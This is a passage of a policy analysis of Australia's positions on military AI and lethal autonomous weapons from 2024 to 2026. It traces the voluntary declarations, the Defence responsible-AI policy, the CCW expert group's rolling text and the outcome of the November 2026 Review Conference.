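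Australia wanted to leave lethal autonomous weapons to the GGE and to keep discussions of other military AI from becoming "inaccessible and diffuse". The two subjects overlap, however, because the Declaration's measures also apply to autonomous weapons. For military AI more broadly, Australia recommended REAIM, the Declaration and the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. It called the first two "preeminent forums". But the Declaration's process stopped that year, so its founder had apparently already left when Australia recommended it.

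Foreign Minister Wong used stronger language at the UN Security Council the next month. In her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025), dated 26 September, she warned that AI's potential use in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems "challenges the future of humanity". She argued that human judgement and conscience had so far restrained nuclear war, whereas AI has no conscience and nobody can hold it accountable, and said that "[d]ecisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". Wong called for rules, norms and standards, praised REAIM and supported the General Assembly resolution it had inspired. She also promoted Australia's candidacy for a Council seat in 2029–30.

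Chile had made almost the same point about life and death when it argued for a ban on autonomous weapons. Wong did not propose a ban or mention a treaty or the CCW. Australia's system of control complies with Wong's principle if the decision over life and death occurs when a commander launches a munition into a limited area of sea. If it occurs when a particular ship is selected, a munition that selects its own target does not comply. Wong did not specify when the decision occurs, so the speech is weak evidence of a change in policy.

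### What the commitments have changed

Supporters value voluntary texts partly because states that would refuse a treaty may still endorse them. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, saw a "growing consensus" in the Declaration, whose new signatories included Libya and the Dominican Republic. Both the United States and China endorsed the Call to Action. But that support was easily lost, with China dropping out at Seoul and the United States at A Coruña. Russia had not joined even the first text. Governments can leave treaties too, but they usually have to give formal notice, whereas the Declaration's meetings could stop without it.

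Horowitz and Kahn argue that middle powers should continue REAIM regardless of how far the United States and China take part. They say treaty talks move too slowly and risk losing touch with what armed forces are doing, while militaries want to learn how to use AI safely. They suggest REAIM could also take over some of the training and support that the Declaration used to offer. Their argument gives willing states a good reason to share working methods, but it does little to support the argument about reach, since the largest military powers would be mostly absent.

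A state can also support both kinds of agreement. Austria and Chile formally proposed treaty negotiations in 2018 and later endorsed the Pathways, and Austria helped chair the Declaration's working groups. The Declaration is "without prejudice" to talks in other forums. Australia's endorsements therefore gave it no reason to resist a treaty, although the voluntary agreements were an alternative it could support.

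The Australian campaigner Matilda Byrne wrote that the Australian government "seems unwilling to place any limits" on autonomous weapons (Byrne (2026), in *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*). She overlooks the limits in IHL, which Australia accepts. But the voluntary texts add no prohibitions, so their value depends on whether they change what Defence does.

Australia can point to one published result of these commitments, the Australian Department of Defence's policy on the responsible use of AI. Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported on 19 March 2026 that Defence had released the policy. The release came 28 months after Australia endorsed the Declaration. Defence states that the policy implements Australia's commitments under the Declaration, the Call to Action and the Blueprint. The policy does not mention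 the Pathways, but it carries a 2025 copyright date, so Defence may have written it before the summit in A Coruña.

The policy's most concrete requirement is that an identifiable "Accountable Officer" must answer for each AI capability. When another officer takes over, for example as the capability moves from acquisition into service, Defence must document the transfer and the outgoing officer must pass on the system's known risks and limits. If Defence follows the rule, programmers, testers and commanders will find it harder to blame one another after an accident. Much of the rest matches the Declaration, including the passages on bias, training, testing and well-defined uses. The match is looser on safeguards, where the Declaration gives the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system as an example, while the policy calls more generally for "provisions for the risk of failure".

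The policy gives much less detail on how the armed forces will carry it out. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) called it "more like a statement of intent" and found no detail on how Defence would test military AI. Britain has appointed responsible AI officers across its defence ministry and published a progress report in 2025. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, called Australia's policy "the right policy" but noted that Defence was still reviewing its doctrine on targeting. The article also raises the question of what standard applies when a soldier has seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a coalition partner's AI. The policy requires an accountable official but does not specify how much checking is enough in that situation.

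In June 2026, The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* argued that rules were lagging behind spending. Australia plans to invest about A$425 billion in military capability by 2035–36, much of it involving AI. The article proposed points at which AI-assisted decisions would have to wait for human review, audits of high-stakes decisions, and a public statement of which decisions Australia will not automate. It warned especially about a crisis over Taiwan or in the South China Sea, when rapid alerts could push leaders to act before they fully understood the situation.

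It is unclear how much of the policy results from the international commitments. The government's 2024 general AI policy had left out the defence portfolio, as The Conversation pointed out, so Defence had a gap to fill in any case. Australia's legal reviews of weapons predate all four texts. There is no public evidence that Defence has altered, delayed or cancelled any system to meet the commitments.

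## Australia in the drafting of an autonomous weapons text, 2024 to 2026

While Australia was endorsing voluntary texts on military AI, its diplomats in Geneva were working on a text about autonomous weapons that could become a treaty. In November 2023, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had told its Group of Governmental Experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2026).

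The wording did not prejudge the instrument's nature, so the elements, or draft provisions, could end up in either a binding protocol or a political declaration. Governments that wanted a treaty could therefore work on the same draft as Australia, which had said that year that the time was "not yet ripe" for one. The group had until the CCW Review Conference in November 2026.

### The rolling text

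Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft known as the rolling text and kept revising it as delegations commented. The 18 December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), has five parts.

Part one describes a LAWS as a weapon that identifies, selects and engages a target. A weapon still counts if a person has set the target parameters, or if a force uses it only against objects. A hypothetical munition that searches an area of sea for warships would therefore be a LAWS. Robert in den Bosch had restored the word "identify" because some delegations considered identification and selection separate phases, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript from March. Since a weapon must perform all three functions to qualify, the extra word may narrow the definition. Another clause allows states to exclude certain types of system later, so they could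 reopen the argument about missile defences on ships.

Part two restates existing law, under which IHL governs every weapon "regardless of the technology used" and its obligations fall on states and people, not on machines, as Australia had long argued. It also repeats an old rule that "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty covers a case, which gives the moral objection to these weapons some legal basis.

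Part three of the draft prohibits forces from using a LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also says that states "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. All other LAWS need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, the draft says that states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure that it can be switched off or will disable itself.

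These bans resemble the draft articles that Australia co-sponsored in 2023, and the limits on area and duration resemble the use parameters in its system of control. The ship-hunting munition would probably comply with the draft, which does not require a person to approve each target. A munition that destroys itself after two hours would also satisfy the rule on switching off, even if nobody could recall it when a warship surrendered after ten minutes.

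Under one measure, states should restrict LAWS to targeting "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out autonomous attacks on soldiers, which goes further than Australia's earlier texts. But the stated purpose is to protect civilians and their property, so the drafters may not have meant to protect soldiers too.

Part four covers the weapon's whole life, including legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and measures against bias in data and excessive trust in machines. States should review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its expected effects. Australia already says it reviews "materially modified" weapons again, and the draft gives a more useful test of which changes matter. For example, new software that lets a weapon recognise tanks behind a layer of tyres would need a review, but a new colour scheme on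 the operator's screen probably would not.

Under part five, on accountability, states "must ensure individual accountability" in accordance with their duties under IHL, and must have ways to investigate incidents that may involve violations. This seems to demand more than state responsibility alone, although the reference to existing duties may mean that it adds no new obligations.

### Australia's defence of the forum

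The UN General Assembly called informal consultations on LAWS in New York for May 2025, opening a rival forum to the GGE, where the text was being drafted. Because the Assembly decides by vote, a process there could go ahead without the states that hold up progress in the CCW. Speaking for 21 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, Australia told the meeting that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards".

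The group gave three reasons. The GGE had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise, and years of work behind it. It was open to observers, including states that had not joined the CCW. It also offered the best chance of an outcome that could achieve "universal acceptance by States". The first reason is the weakest, since governments can send the same experts to another forum. The third is the strongest, because the major military powers take part in the CCW.

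The CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can stop its work. Reaching Critical Will reported that the annual meeting of the parties in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. Australia responded with two papers. In its own *Working paper* (2025), it deeply regretted the shortened meeting and wrote that "obstructionist tactics" must cease, but did not name the states responsible. In the second, also titled *Working paper* (2025), Australia and 49 other states objected to attempts to keep observers such as the Red Cross and campaign groups from taking full part.

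At the 2026 sessions, Russia said it would confirm the rules of procedure only if non-governmental groups kept to their field of expertise and made no accusations against states. If they broke this condition, it said, the decision on the rules would become "null and void". The GGE was therefore open to observers, as Australia had said in New York, but under terms that a single state could withdraw.

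The joint paper's 49 co-sponsors included Austria, Chile and Mexico, which wanted a treaty. The paper therefore shows that Australia could lead a broad coalition on procedure, but it does not show Australia's view of a treaty. Australia also helped pay for delegates from countries outside the CCW to attend both GGE sessions in 2026.

In its own paper, Australia remained "convinced that the CCW is equipped to address new weapons technologies", a few paragraphs after complaining that the parties could not hold a debate. It also reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to ending the harm from anti-personnel mines and to the convention that bans them. Australia evidently considers that convention worth having, although it was negotiated outside the CCW and the major military powers have not joined it. To argue against a separate process on LAWS, Australia therefore needs to explain why autonomous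 weapons are different. In its May statement, it cited only the subject's complexity and the GGE's expertise.

Other delegations worried that seeking consensus would weaken the text. In a United Nations (2026) transcript of the March meeting, Pakistan's delegate recalled how the 2023 session ended. At one or two in the morning, the chair was asking delegates whether they could live with each passage, and by the end they had deleted almost everything of substance. Belgium warned against another round of deletions and said that commanders and arms manufacturers wanted clear rules because they would be held accountable if something went wrong.

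### The 2026 sessions

Australia spoke more often than most delegations in March 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted statements from 49 countries. Australia made between five and nine, and only Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil made more. The count does not cover the content of the statements. No Australian proposal from 2025 or 2026 was found on the wording of the definition, the prohibitions, the review of modified weapons or accountability.

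The hardest argument in March was about the human role. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Some delegations argued that control over weapons is not a term in existing IHL. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century. The wording matters because a commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, whereas control suggests some continuing power over the weapon. Australia's phrase, "system of control", covers everything from design to use and could fit either reading. It is unclear which wording Australia preferred, partly because delegations discussed the question in informal meetings without campaign groups present.

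In den Bosch circulated a new version in June, turned it into a draft report in July and offered further suggestions in August. On 3 September, the second-last day of the final session, he presented another revision. The United Nations (2026) transcript of that meeting contains Australia's clearest statement on the text. Australia was "broadly supportive" and thought the revision "a firm basis on which this group can achieve consensus". It asked delegations to raise only changes that were needed for agreement and could achieve it. It said it would comment that evening, in an informal session, on the role of the human. Japan endorsed Australia's appeal, and South Korea was ready to accept the text as it stood.

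The revision was already weaker than the December draft. In den Bosch had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters, leaving them to possible future negotiations. Some delegations had rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and warned against further cuts. Australia's short statement did not mention the deletion.

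The loss matters because a ban on use takes effect only in war, when an army may already have thousands of the weapons in store. Article 36 reviews should stop an unlawful weapon earlier, but few states conduct them.

Delegations also disputed whether the text should require weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable. A predictable weapon behaves as its users expect, a reliable one does so consistently, and a traceable one leaves a record from which investigators can work out why it attacked. At consultations in January, some participants complained that previously agreed language on all three was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will. In September Mexico welcomed the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Mexico also shared Belgium's concern about the word "substantial", which in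 den Bosch replaced with "material" the next day because he found such wording ambiguous.

Australia should have found predictability easy to support, since it had argued in 2017 that an unpredictable weapon would have no military use.

According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, in den Bosch told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The previous day's draft had recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Norwegian writer Magnus Løvold (2026) called the adopted version "heavily watered-down" and blamed those two countries, but did not list what they had removed. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Still, delegates who wanted stronger rules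 had called the previous day's text a minimum, so any further cuts would have left it below what they considered acceptable.

By not blocking the report, Australia accepted a set of elements for an instrument on LAWS, which it had not done in 2018. This did not commit it to a treaty. France and Portugal had pointed out during the session that the group was not negotiating one.

### Support for negotiations

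Many governments wanted to go further and open negotiations on the basis of the draft. Brazil took this position on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025. A year later 76 states held it, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to Automated Decision Research. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that some supporters of Brazil's paper had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

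There was less agreement among the states doing most of the drafting. Of the 26 delegations that spoke most in March, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not and five had declared no position. Australia has not been confirmed as one of the 76. In its statement of 3 September, it called the text a basis for consensus within the group, a smaller commitment than calling it a basis for negotiations.

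In 2025, 156 states backed General Assembly resolution L.41, which asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A vote in favour would not have contradicted Australia's defence of the CCW, because the resolution kept the work there. It would, however, have gone somewhat beyond Australia's "not yet ripe" position. No confirmed Australian vote or explanation of vote has been found for L.41 or for the Assembly's other resolutions on LAWS between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, Australia told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the GGE had made important progress and that it wanted the group to continue, according to the United Nations record.

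### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. Australia was not one of the seven. Løvold reported that a clear majority early in the week backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

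By Thursday evening the plan's main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. Friday's compromise proposal was a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law, with further rules only "where appropriate". That would have been close to Australia's view that states need to apply the law they have. Later versions replaced the protocol with an instrument containing both binding and non-binding elements.

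At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. They left its legal status undecided.

Accounts differ on who was most responsible. Løvold names Russia and the United States in his headline, but his description of the last night is mainly about Russia. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), a news report, lists the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which nearly 100 countries supported. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant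 achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed pessimistically. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, saw it only as a two-year delay.

Both views have some merit. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one by calling for an instrument rather than elements of one. But the parties could fulfil the new mandate with a political declaration, and the 2023 mandate had not ruled out a treaty.

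No Australian speech on the future mandate is known from the conference or from the preparatory committee in September. The parties took the decision by consensus, so Australia did not block it, but that does not show whether it would have accepted the word "negotiate". The outcome broadly fits Australia's earlier positions, because the work stays in the CCW and Australia does not yet have to say whether it would join a treaty. It may have to by 2028, when the parties are due to finish the instrument. Even then, any one of them could refuse to make it binding.
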